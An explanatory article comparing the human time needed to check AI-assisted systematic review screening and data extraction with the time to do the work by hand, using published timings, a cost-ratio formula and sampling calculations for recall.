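# The cost of checking a machine-made systematic review compared with producing one

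## How a systematic review is made and what it costs people to make one

A systematic review is a study that finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on one question, following a protocol that its authors fix in advance. Doctors, guideline panels and governments rely on them because any single study can mislead, and an expert summarising a field from memory tends to leave out studies they have not read. The method developed in medicine and has spread to fields such as environmental science and software engineering. Its best-known standards come from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research.

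A team usually takes about a year or more to make a systematic review by hand. AI systems can now do most of the steps in minutes, but people still have to check the result, which also takes time. Some reviewers have measured whether checking takes less time than the work it replaces.

### One review, step by step

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Daniel, want to know whether text-message reminders help adults with high blood pressure take their tablets. (They and their numbers are invented; the rules they follow are real.)

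They start with the protocol, in which they specify the people the review covers, the treatment (reminders by text), the comparison (usual care), the outcomes (tablets taken, and blood pressure after six months) and the kind of study they will include, here randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the reminders. They enter the protocol in PROSPERO, a public register at the University of York, before they have seen any results, so readers can tell whether the criteria changed later. PROSPERO's administrators look over the protocol before they register it, which is the first outside check on the review.

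A librarian then turns the question into a database query, joining synonyms with "or" and separate concepts with "and". A second librarian may check the query for mistakes, as one did for *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 34 studies on the resources used to make reviews. Cochrane's list of conduct standards, *Performing the review (C24-C75)*, sets a minimum of three bibliographic sources, plus trial registers and the reference lists of the included studies. Each search result is a record, which is one title with its abstract. Suppose the librarian hands over 1,000 records after duplicates are removed.

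Ruth and Daniel then screen the studies. They read the 1,000 titles and abstracts and keep 60 that might fit, then read those 60 papers in full and keep ten trials. This produces a list of included studies and a list of rejected ones with reasons. They do dual independent work, meaning that both of them make every decision without seeing each other's answers and settle their differences afterwards. Cochrane requires this for decisions on full papers and calls it desirable, but not mandatory, for titles and abstracts. The case for using two people at that earlier stage too is fairly strong. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts.

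Data extraction means collecting the facts and numbers the review needs from each of the ten trials, such as how many people were in each group, how many tablets they took, and what their blood pressure was at six months. Some numbers have to be calculated, because a trial may report a confidence interval where the review needs a standard deviation. The result is a table with a row for each trial. Cochrane requires two independent extractions of outcome data, because those numbers directly affect the conclusions, and considers a second extraction of descriptive facts highly desirable.

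To save time, Ruth can extract the data alone, and Daniel can then check her table against the papers and correct it where needed. This is verification, which means checking and, if necessary, correcting work that another person or a model has already done. Unlike in dual independent work, Daniel sees an answer before he has formed his own. Reviewers were already giving up this independence to save time before AI was available. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues report an average of 107 minutes per study for one extraction plus verification, compared with 172 minutes for two independent extractions.

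Some of the ten trials will be more trustworthy than others, so Ruth and Daniel do a risk-of-bias assessment, judging how far each trial's design or conduct may have distorted its result. They check whether the allocation was really random, whether many people dropped out, and whether whoever measured the blood pressure knew who had received reminders. They rate each point as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and support each rating with a quotation or another source that a later checker can look up. Here too, two people must judge independently.

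The last step is synthesis, which combines the extracted results into conclusions. If the trials are similar enough, Ruth and Daniel use meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. In the simplest version, a trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. In one of the ten trials, reminders lowered blood pressure by 4 points, with a standard error of 1. In another, they lowered it by 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the combined drop for these two is (1 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 1.25, or 3.4 points.

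Suppose Ruth types the first result with the wrong sign, as a rise of 4. The combined result becomes a rise of 3 points, and the review concludes that reminders do harm. Cochrane requires authors to compare the size and direction of the effects in the review with those in the original papers, partly to catch this kind of slip. It also recommends that two people independently rate how certain the whole body of evidence is. But none of its synthesis standards requires or recommends that a second person redo the statistics.

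### Weeks, hours and dollars

Published estimates of the cost come as calendar time, as labour or as money, and they do not convert neatly into one another.

The most familiar figure, 67 weeks, is calendar time. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) counted the weeks from registered start to publication for 195 completed reviews from PROSPERO. The mean was 67.3 weeks and the range was 6 to 186. The average team had five people, but multiplying five people by 67 weeks would greatly overstate the work involved, because academics fit reviews around their other duties and the total includes the time a manuscript spends in peer review.

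A newer estimate separates the work from the wait for publication. Bugajska, Hild and colleagues (2025), in *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, found that reviews of animal studies took a median of 11.5 months from start to journal submission and 16.2 months, about 70 weeks, from start to publication. The review teams had expected to finish in 6.8 months. Both studies describe only published reviews, and only about half of the 1,365 animal review protocols that Bugajska and colleagues traced led to one.

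Hours of labour matter most for a comparison with checking time, but the evidence on them is thinner. The oldest estimate still cited comes from Allen and Olkin (1999), who used time logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company. Borah and colleagues quote their median as 1,110 hours, with a range from 216 to 2,518. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found three studies that covered every step of a review. Two were simulations based on surveys of reviewers or on published rates, with averages of 881 and 1,312 person-hours. In the third, a team using the automation tools available in 2020 logged 61 hours on one real review. That review included only eight studies, so its total is weak evidence of how long a typical review takes.

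Their survey also collected timings for single tasks, which are enough to estimate roughly how long the work would take Ruth and Daniel. The search figure comes from *It takes longer than you think* (Bullers, Howard and colleagues, 2018), a survey of medical librarians. The right-hand column assumes that two people work independently on screening, extraction and risk of bias.

| Task | Published human time | Ruth and Daniel's review |
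|---|---|---|
| Search | 26.9 hours per review (mean) | 27 hours |
| Screening 1,000 titles and abstracts | 0.13 to 2.88 per minute, per person | 12 to 256 hours |
| Fetching 60 full papers | 4 minutes each | 4 hours |
| Screening 60 full papers | 4.3 to 5 minutes each, per person | 9 to 10 hours |
| Extracting data from 10 trials | 172 minutes each, for two people | 29 hours |
| Risk of bias in 10 trials | 21 minutes each, per person | 7 hours |

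The total is somewhere between 90 and 330 hours, and nearly all of the spread comes from screening. The fastest published screening speed is 22 times the slowest, so any claim about hours saved in screening depends heavily on the human speed chosen as the baseline. The total also leaves out the protocol, settling disagreements, the statistics, writing and project management, which take substantial time. Administration and planning took the largest share in the simulation that reached 1,312 hours, and selecting studies and extracting data came to roughly half of the 881-hour simulation. Even an AI that did the screening and extraction perfectly, with nobody checking, would leave people with a good part of the labour.

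Michelson and Reuter (2019), in *The significant cost of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, estimated that a review costs about $141,000. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, cite that estimate together with a yearly cost of more than $18 million for an average academic institution. The dollar figure helps show why institutions want automation, but it is less useful for judging whether automation works because it does not separate the steps that AI can take over from the ones it cannot.

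### What AI does now and what it leaves to people

AI tools now exist for every stage of Ruth and Daniel's project. A language model can suggest a review question, translate a query from one database's syntax to another's, sort records into relevant and irrelevant, fill in the extraction table, propose risk-of-bias ratings and draft the text. Reviewers most often turn for guidance to RAISE, a project started by people from Cochrane and other evidence-synthesis organisations. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a set of slides from April 2026 by two project members, Thomas and Hair, divides these uses by the kind of check they need. When a model proposes questions, translates queries or drafts text, people should verify the output itself. When it screens, extracts or assesses quality, the team should validate the tool, which means testing whether it performs well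 enough on this particular review. Thomas and Hair say that the field has no consensus on what counts as well enough. On synthesis, one of their slides consists of the sentence "Summarisation is not synthesis".

A RAISE table from February 2026, which Cochrane has reproduced in part, recommends human verification even when a model only suggests review questions. It warns that the questions may be incomplete, irrelevant or biased, or may duplicate past reviews.

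Guidance in software engineering is stricter. In *GUEST*, a set of 51 recommendations, Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) see generative AI as a cost-effective help with repetitive screening and second checks. For risk of bias and synthesis in words, they would let it check human work but not produce the first version. They also want teams to report all the human effort that a tool needs, which a buyer would want to know. Cochrane and three other review organisations are more permissive. They say in a joint position statement that authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review, and should use it with human oversight.

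The effect on the budget is clearest in data extraction. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, timed the work on 20 studies. A person took 36 minutes per study. The model took 26.6 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes checking its output. The total time fell by more than half, and checking made up about 97% of what remained. The model is now old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes to correct. The rest of the checking would not get much shorter, because a reader still has to find a number in the paper to know whether it is right.

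How much a team saves also depends on whose work the AI replaces. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose keeping the first human extractor and giving the second extraction to the model, so that the second person only settles differences between the two extractions. One person would still extract all the data by hand, so the team can save time only on the second person's work.

AI safety researchers study a more general form of this problem, called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI work that they lack the ability or resources to do themselves. Many of the proposed methods assume that it is easier to judge whether an answer is correct than to produce a correct one. This difference in difficulty is called the generation-verification gap. A sudoku has a wide gap because filling in the grid may take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute or two. In a systematic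 review, people can measure the gap by timing both tasks on the same papers, first extracting a trial's results from scratch and then checking a table that a model has filled in.

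## How to compare checking time with production time

Suppose a model has filled in the extraction table for Ruth and Daniel's ten trials. Ruth has already spent time writing the prompt and testing it on a few papers. Daniel now checks each item against the paper, and where he finds a mistake he corrects it. On average, the human time per item is

s/n + c + e × r

where s is the time for set-up and validation, n is the number of items that share it, c is the time to check one item, e is the share of items that need correcting, and r is the time to correct one. An item can be a record, a number or a whole trial, as long as it means the same thing throughout. Dividing the sum by g, the time people need to produce one item themselves, gives the cost ratio. At a ratio of 1 the AI has saved no human time, and above 1 it has added some. The model's running time stays out of the sum unless a person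 has to sit and wait for it.

### Why the cost does not fall to zero

Better models mainly reduce e, the share of items that need correcting. If a model made no mistakes, e × r would disappear, but c + s/n would remain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proves more generally that an AI-assisted job can never take less time than the worker spends on prompting, waiting and checking, however accurate the model is. Lijo compares this result to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole.

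Reviewing and redoing a model's work can cancel most or all of the time it saves. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, adds together the model's running time, the time an expert takes to review the output, and the time to redo the task by hand whenever the output is not good enough. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, produced its versions 90 times faster than the experts. But graders preferred its work to the human expert's only 39% of the time, and with reviewing and redoing included, using it was only 1.12 times faster than doing the work by hand. The older GPT-4o produced its versions 327 times faster than the experts, but using it was slower than working by hand once reviewing and redoing were included.

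Because *GDPval* assumes that an expert redoes a failed task from scratch, r equals g, and the time ratio is c/g + e. For GPT-5 that is 109/404 + 0.61, or 0.88. The failure rate of 0.61 is probably too high, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing entries as acceptable but weaker than the human's. The checking term, 109/404 or 0.27, doesn't depend on the model's quality, so even a perfect and instant model could make this way of working only about 3.7 times faster, as Lijo calculates, unless the review became quicker.

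A team could avoid this limit by checking only some items, but it would first need evidence that the tool is accurate enough, and collecting that evidence is part of s. Lijo gives the rule of thumb that, to be 95% confident the error rate is below p, a team must check about 3/p items and find no errors. For a 1% error rate, that means 300 items. Ruth and Daniel's table has only 210 (ten trials with 21 facts each), so they would check all of it before they had grounds to stop. Many tools are not yet this reliable anyway. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating reviews. Among 118 language-model papers with a wholly positive verdict on the tool, 52% still reported that it fell short of the reliability or performance its intended role required.

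### A worked example with 75 trials

Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, timed both the checking of output from a tool called ExaCT and the manual data extraction that this checking would replace. ExaCT looks for 21 facts in a trial report, such as the sample size, dose and funding source. For each fact, it shows the five sentences most likely to contain the answer and highlights the relevant words. Kiritchenko, de Bruijn and colleagues, who describe the tool in *ExaCT* (2010), built it before large language models existed, using a statistical classifier and simple rules such as taking the first date in a sentence about when enrolment started. ExaCT's error rate is therefore a poor guide to what current AI can do, but the timing study is a good example of how to measure the ratio of checking time to production time.

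Three experienced reviewers each extracted the data from 25 trials by hand, verified a colleague's extraction for another 25, and reviewed and amended ExaCT's output for the last 25. Because of this rotation, nobody timed a task on a paper they had already read. They timed the tasks with a stopwatch, to the nearest five seconds.

| Task | Median per trial | Total for 75 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One person extracts by hand | 16.4 minutes | 21.6 hours |
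| A second person verifies the extraction | 8.0 minutes | 10.7 hours |
| Both together | 24.7 minutes | 32.3 hours |
| One person reviews and amends ExaCT's output | 13.8 minutes | 17.9 hours |

The ratio of checking time to production time is 13.8/16.4, or 0.84, when one person extracts by hand, and 13.8/24.7, or 0.56, when the pair does. Checking a human colleague's work took 8.0/16.4, or 0.49, of the time that doing the work took.

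The totals give nearly the same ratios as the medians, but that is partly luck. Lijo reanalysed 246 tasks from a study of software developers by METR, a group that evaluates AI, and found that AI made the work 19% slower on the typical task and 24% slower in total hours. Total hours are more useful for a team planning a budget.

The ratio of 0.56 also depends on having one person handle each trial instead of two, a change that has little to do with the tool. If the second person still verified everything, and that took as long as before, the total would be 17.9 + 10.7 hours, or 0.89 of the pair's time. The same timings therefore give a saving of 44%, 16% or 11%, depending on whom the tool replaces and what the team compares it with.

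Checking ExaCT's extractions took much longer than checking a colleague's, mainly because there was more to correct. In a typical trial, about 10 of the 21 facts were fully correct (a median of 48%), most of the others were partly right, and about four were entirely wrong. ExaCT did not get the eligibility criteria fully right in any of the 75 trials. It often helped reviewers find the right place in the paper faster, but Gates and colleagues report that the work otherwise often resembled manual extraction, because people had to add or amend data from the text.

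This rough calculation treats each fact as one item and assumes that checking an answer from ExaCT takes as long as checking one from a colleague. The checking time per fact, c, is then 8.0 minutes divided by 21, or 23 seconds, and the time to extract a fact from scratch, g, is 47 seconds. The other 5.8 minutes went on correcting about 11 facts, so the time per correction, r, is about 32 seconds. With an error rate, e, of 0.52, the human time per fact is 23 + 0.52 × 32, or roughly 39 seconds, which gives the ratio of 0.84 again. If every correction had taken as long as extracting the fact from scratch, the ratio would have been slightly above 1 and the tool would have saved no time. If ExaCT had made no mistakes, the ratio would have fallen to 0.49, the same as for checking a colleague's work.

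The assumption about c is debatable. The 8 minutes include fixing the colleague's slips, and ExaCT displays its source sentences, which should make checking easier, but the reviewers had never used the tool before. Kiritchenko and colleagues found that the average time to review and correct an article fell from 9 minutes 31 seconds to 7 minutes 21 seconds after they improved ExaCT's interface, for instance by letting the user jump from a suggestion to its place in the article. They tested the two versions on different articles, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that a better display can reduce c even when the model stays the same.

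The value of r also varies with the type of mistake. In 10% of the tasks that Kiritchenko and colleagues tested, the user only had to mark which of the five sentences were relevant. In 4%, the user had to find and add a sentence that ExaCT had missed, which took longer because it meant searching the paper.

### How published savings can mislead

Zabaleta and Lin found that 38% of papers since 2023 on software products for reviews reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of papers on language models. When papers do give figures, it helps to check what the totals include.

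The largest time savings tend to come from comparing a machine's running time with human working time and leaving out the time spent checking. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports about 176 human hours for nine review tasks and about 7 minutes of processing by the fastest version of GPT-5, a roughly 1,500-fold difference. However, the researchers needed three days to generate all the outputs from the different versions. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an AI system did in 20 hours what would take people an estimated 385, which the paper presents as a 19.3-fold gain. The 20 hours include no human checking, although the paper concludes that the output needs human review. It leaves measuring the benefit to people for future work.

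*LUMEN* (2026) is more careful. It compares 3.5 to 10.8 hours of machine time, costing $19 to $29, with the familiar 67 weeks, but warns that the dollar figure excludes researchers' time for defining the question, validating the outputs and interpreting the results. It suggests comparing months of screening and extraction with hours of validation. This is fairer, but someone still has to time the validation.

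Even a short check can use up much of a small time saving. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 studies of time savings. One reported saving 3.3 hours on 487 abstracts, but according to a footnote, people needed two extra hours to cross-check exclusions and decide on unclear records. If the 3.3 hours do not already account for this, the saving was only 1.3 hours.

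Researchers also leave out the time they spend writing prompts and learning the tool. *AI-assisted evidence screening method for systematic reviews in environmental research* does count this set-up time. The team spent six hours refining prompts and two hours fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own examples). Spread over 920 screening decisions, those eight hours come to about half a minute each. On a review with 100 decisions, they would come to 4.8 minutes each, more than the 4.5 minutes the paper allows for screening an article by hand. A tool that saves a lot of time on large reviews may therefore save none on small ones. The paper's tally includes no time for people to check the model's decisions.

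Often nobody has timed the human work. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) assumes 30 seconds per abstract, which gives 14 hours for two people to screen one review and 129 hours for another. It then reports a 50% saving from replacing one person with a model. Any assumed speed would give the same 50%, because each person accounts for half the total. The number of hours saved depends on the assumed speed, though, and 30 seconds is near the fast end of the published range, so the true number could well be larger.

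Timing people is safer than asking them how long they took. In *LOCATE*, a study of ways to keep reviews up to date, the researchers concluded that reviewers' monthly time logs tended to overestimate the work, and replaced them with a standard time per record. According to Lijo, METR's software developers were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated AI's effect on their speed. *GDPval* uses both methods. Software recorded the reviewing time, while the experts reported how long the original work took and other experts checked those reports.

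The choice of comparator can make almost any tool look good. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention an earlier project in which people spent 8 to 20 hours on each article. Comparing that with their own 7 minutes 21 seconds would suggest a gain of 65 times or more. They warn against this comparison because the earlier project collected far more information, in much finer detail. Abogunrin and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 studies found time savings above 50%, but the tool replaced a reviewer in some of these studies and only supported one in others. Their table also lists Gates and colleagues' extraction study as abstract screening, and gives the larger saving as 24.4 hours when it was 14.4.

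Checkers also work faster on papers they already know. In *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, a reviewer who had screened the records for the original review screened them again with AI assistance. The paper acknowledges that this familiarity may have influenced the decisions, and it would make a timing comparison unreliable too. Familiarity may explain the short checking times reported by ExaCT's developers. Their checker, a co-author who had selected the test articles, took about half as long per article as Gates and colleagues' reviewers. Her articles were also easier for the tool, since all of them described drug trials and 66% of the answers were fully correct.

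Finally, a time saving means little if the finished work is worse. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. Judged by time alone, the second analyst looks much more productive. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* reports a task that took researchers about 30 hours and took each of six models, all now old, about 5 minutes. The paper rates four of the six results as bad and none as good.

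Lower quality can also create work at a later step. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and several models on the same 1,131 records. One Gemini set-up found slightly more of the eligible studies than the human screeners, 83.9% compared with at most 82.9%. But it kept 57% of the records, while the human screeners kept 42% to 45%, so it left at least 130 more papers to read in full. At the published speeds of 4.3 to 5 minutes per paper, that adds more than nine hours for each reader, which would not be counted if only the first screening step were timed.

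A fair test therefore reports the accuracy of the finished work as well as the time taken. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports both for a language model that cut extraction from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds per task. If the AI-assisted work is faster but contains more errors, Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per item by the increase in the share of items that still contain an error. The tool saves time overall only if finding and correcting an error takes less time than the result. ExaCT saved a median of 2.6 minutes per trial compared with one person working by hand. If it also left one more faulty table in every 50 trials, it would be worth using only if a faulty table took less than 130 minutes to find and correct. Gates and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the finished tables, so the real limit for ExaCT is unknown.

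## Checking which studies the AI kept and which it rejected

Suppose a language model screens Ruth and Daniel's 1,000 records, keeps 60 and rejects 940. They can check the 60 in about an hour. Any irrelevant records they overlook will do little harm, because they will read those papers in full anyway and throw out the ones that don't fit. The other 940 are harder. A mistake there is an omission, a relevant study that the review leaves out, and later steps are unlikely to bring it to light. To find every omission, Ruth and Daniel would have to read all 940 abstracts, which is 94% of the work they gave to the model. (They would still miss any study that the search never returned, which needs a different check.)

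### When people read every rejected record

In real reviews, the kept and rejected piles are often about this uneven. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues ran three models, all now old, on five reviews that people had already screened (*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, 2026). Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 824 of the 10,819 records, about 8%, and missed two of the 181 eligible studies. Both missed studies were among the 2,741 records it rejected in one review.

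The model keeps more records when a team tells it to keep anything doubtful. Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026), in *TiAb Review Plugin*, tested such a prompt on five public sets of records. The model found 94% to 100% of the relevant records, but only 2% to 15% of what it kept was relevant, and people would have had to read 12% to 51% of all the records.

Some teams check every record the AI rejected. In *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management*, Oliveira, Lopes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to screen abstracts for a scoping review, which maps the evidence on a topic and usually doesn't grade its quality. The model marked 40 records for inclusion, 15 as uncertain and 1,960 for exclusion, with a short reason for each. One person then checked all 1,960 exclusions and reversed one.

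The check therefore covered the same records as the original task. Oliveira and colleagues report no timings, but at 1.04 minutes per record, a human screening speed that Figalová and colleagues logged in their comparison of people and models, the 55 kept records would take just under an hour and the 1,960 rejected ones about 34 hours. The ratio of checking time to screening time would be about 1 against one person screening by hand and about 0.5 against dual independent screening, but a team could get that saving without any AI by dropping the second person. The model's reasons may have let the checker go faster than this, since it is easier to confirm that a study was done on rats than to check a list of criteria, but nobody seems to have timed it.

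The 34 hours of checking gave the review a second opinion on each record, although the person giving it had already seen the first.

### What the published timings leave out

Most studies that time AI screening count the hours people spend on the records the AI kept and don't check the ones it rejected. Trad, Yammine and colleagues (2025) report the largest saving in *Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models*. They had GPT-4 repeat the screening of 14,439 records from a finished review on vitamin D and falls. Their reviewer screened about 100 abstracts an hour, so one person would need 144.4 hours for all of them. Reading the 1,680 papers that people had originally kept, at an assumed 15 minutes each, would take another 420 hours. GPT-4 needed six hours for both stages and left 78 papers for people to read, which would take 19.5 hours at the same speed. The estimated total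 therefore falls from 564.4 hours to 25.5, a reduction of 95.5%. If only human hours count, the cost ratio is about 0.03.

That ratio leaves out the time spent fetching papers. Trad and colleagues excluded it because every route requires it, but GPT-4 passed 3,298 records to the full-text stage, almost twice as many as people did. At the published speed of four minutes per paper, fetching the extra 1,618 papers would take about 108 hours, more than four times the total for the AI route. If fetching is included for both routes, the AI route reduces the time by about 64%.

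It also leaves out any check for omissions. GPT-4's 78 papers included all 20 studies in the finished review, so its recall was perfect, but the team knew this only because people had already screened every record. A team starting a new review could not tell from the 78 papers whether the 14,361 rejected records contained a 21st study.

In the same paper, the team also tested Rayyan, a screening program with an older type of classifier that learns from human decisions. With one setting, screening the abstracts took 54.7 hours, including 20 hours to train the program, and missed one of the 20 studies. A more cautious setting took 81.3 hours and missed none. Finding the last study took 26.6 more hours of reading, and without the answer key a team could not have known whether those hours would find one study, five or none.

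AI-assisted screening can also be fast because it misses most of the studies it should find. *Human, AI, or Both?*, a conference abstract by Younan, Gao and colleagues for the health-economics meeting ISPOR Europe 2026, compared three ways of screening 4,252 records. The totals below are the reported times per abstract multiplied by the number of records.

| Workflow | Time per abstract | Total for 4,252 records | Sensitivity |
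|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | about 1 minute | 71 hours | 64.8% |
| Person and AI | 0.15 to 0.25 minutes | 11 to 18 hours | 14.3% |
| AI alone | 0.011 minutes | 47 minutes | 39.4% |

The person-and-AI workflow was four to seven times faster than two people but found less than a quarter as many of the relevant records. Why it did worse than the AI alone is unclear. Younan and colleagues conclude that people have to rescreen what the AI workflows excluded. With a sensitivity of 14.3% and a specificity of 99.7%, the person-and-AI workflow must have rejected at least 85% of the records. If two people rescreened those at the original speed, the total would come to at least 1 minute per abstract, and the workflow would no longer save time. If one person rescreened them in half the time, the workflow and rescreening together would take about 0.6 to 0.7 times as long as the original screening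 by two people. None of these figures includes setting up the AI workflow, which took "considerable upfront effort".

Figalová and colleagues timed human screening most carefully. One experienced reviewer took 1,176 minutes to screen 1,131 records, and four student assistants, who divided the same records among themselves, took 1,628 minutes in total, or 1.44 per record. Running GPT-5.4 on those records took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention, plus about five to combine the output files. The model's recall was 82.6% in its first run, compared with 82.9% for the reviewer and 82.3% for the students. On this evidence, the model roughly matched the reviewer's recall with about 2% of the human time. But the reviewer missed about a sixth of the eligible studies, so a team that wants better recall has to check the rejected records, whether a person or the model did the screening.

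Reviewers can shorten that check by reading only the records on which the person and the model disagree. *ReviewGenie* reports that two people averaged 3.5 minutes on each of 1,027 abstracts, about 17 working days between them, while the automated system took 11 minutes. The researchers then rechecked the 24 records that people had kept and the system had rejected, and judged that the system was right about all of them. Reading 24 abstracts at that speed takes about an hour and a half. However, the researchers could identify those 24 only because people had already read all 1,027.

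### How large a random sample has to be

A team that doesn't want to read every study the AI rejected can read a random sample of them. The sample size it needs depends on what it wants to claim.

Suppose people have confirmed 100 relevant studies in the kept pile, and the team wants to be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. If the model missed five studies, recall is 100/105, or 95.2%, and the claim is true. If it missed six, recall is 100/106, or 94.3%, and the claim is false. The sample therefore has to be large enough that six misses would be unlikely to escape it. When the team reads a random fraction f of the rejected records, each missed study has a 1 − f chance of escaping, and the chance that all m missed studies escape is roughly

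(1 − f)^m

For 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m). With m = 6, f is 0.39, so the team must read 39% of the rejected records and find no misses among them. With only 20 relevant studies in the kept pile, one miss leaves recall at 20/21, or 95.2%, but two lower it to 20/22, or 90.9%, so m is 2 and the team must read 78% of the rejected records.

The same calculation gives the share of the rejected pile that a team must read, without finding a miss, to be 95% confident of other levels of recall:

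| Relevant studies found | For 95% recall | For 90% recall | For 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 78% | 63% |
| 20 | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| 60 | 53% | 35% | 17% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The minimum amount of reading is the same however good the model is, because the team doesn't know how good it is. With a mediocre model, the team has to read more only if the sample turns up a miss. It then adds that study back and reads further, because one miss makes others more likely. With 100 studies in the kept pile, a single miss in the sample raises the share the team must read from 39% to about 52%. With 20, the share rises from 78% to about 86%.

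Most reviews fall in the part of the table where the checker must read a large share of the rejected records. According to field data that Kataoka and colleagues cite, the median review has 2,928 records to screen, and about 1% of records end up in the final synthesis. Such a review would include about 29 studies, so m is again 2 and the checker would have to read 78% of the rejected records. For Ruth and Daniel, with ten trials, a single omission would make the 95% claim false, and they would have to read 893 of the 940 rejected abstracts. For the vitamin D review, with its 20 studies, reading 78% of the rejected records by the usual two steps would take more than 400 hours and raise the cost ratio from 0.03 to almost 0.8.

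Ruth and Daniel could make the task easier by counting every record that deserves a full reading as relevant. If all 60 records in the kept pile deserve one, the required share falls from 95% to 53%. This definition is also simpler to check, because they can judge relevance from the abstract. But the two definitions can give very different results for the same tool. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept 100% of the studies in the final review, but between 58% and 100% of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage. A low figure for the abstract stage may only mean that the people were generous in what they kept, so a team should say which definition it used.

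### Three reviews that sampled

Many teams check a 10% sample of the studies the AI rejected. In the example with 100 studies found and six missed, that sample would contain none of the six more than half the time (0.9^6 is 0.53). In the review where Gemini 2.0 Flash missed two studies, it would have contained neither about 81% of the time.

In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Claude proposed to keep 24 of 687 records, and both reviewers examined all 24. A second screening of a random 66 of the 663 rejected records found no mistakes. Taken alone, this sample shows only, with 95% confidence, that Claude missed fewer than about 29 relevant records, a limit higher than the number it kept.

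A sample that finds a miss is more informative, but the headline recall figure can obscure that miss. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed research on how language models judge whether software behaves correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the review's 2,245 records, keeping 178 and rejecting 2,067. Two people, who saw neither the model's decisions nor each other's, then screened all 178 kept records and a random 207 of the rejected ones. They settled on 115 records worth keeping. The model had kept 114 of these and rejected one, so its recall on the records they checked was 99.1%.

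The one miss was in a sample of a tenth of the rejected records, so the best estimate is ten misses altogether and a recall of 114/124, or 92%. Mughal and Bilal scale up the result in the same way, projecting about nine further misses among the 1,860 records that nobody reread, with a plausible range from 0 to about 50. They state that the 99.1% recall covers only the set they verified. With their range, the model's true recall could be anywhere between about 69% and 99%. Sampling left this uncertainty, but it meant that the two people read 385 records each instead of 2,245, about a sixth of the full task.

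Even a low error rate can mean many missed studies when the AI rejects a large number of records. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) used a combination of open models to screen 40,981 records for a review of review automation. The models kept 4,165, which people then checked, and rejected 36,816. In a random sample of 500 rejected records, people found two that belonged in the review. That is an error rate of 0.4%, which would mean about 147 missed studies among all the rejected records. Since the review had found 1,819 relevant records, its recall was probably about 92.5%, but with only two misses in the sample, it could plausibly have been as low as 77% or as high as 99%.

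Zabaleta and Lin had chosen this combination of models because it found every relevant record in a hand-labelled test set. They drew that test set from 2,000 hand-labelled records, of which only 52 were relevant. By the rule of thumb Lijo gives, even a perfect score on all 52 would allow an omission rate of up to about 6%. The perfect test result is therefore compatible with the later results from the sample.

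Sampling works best in reviews this large. With 1,819 relevant records found, recall would be below 95% only if at least 96 others had been missed. A sample of about 1,130 rejected records, 3% of the total, would therefore have been enough to support a claim of at least 95% recall if none of them turned out to be relevant. Ruth and Daniel would have to read almost as many abstracts to check their review of ten trials.

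The results of checking a sample also apply only to the run it came from. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and files. The two runs had almost identical recall, but they disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one of them kept. If a team reruns its model after checking a sample, the new run rejects a partly different set of eligible studies.

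### Knowing when to stop reading a ranked list

In active learning, an older method, people make all the decisions and the model sets the order in which they see the records. A person screens a first batch, the model learns from those decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant next, and the cycle repeats. Most of the relevant studies turn up early, and after a while the person finds almost nothing useful. If they stop there, the unread records are treated as rejected, and the team faces the same question about what those records contain.

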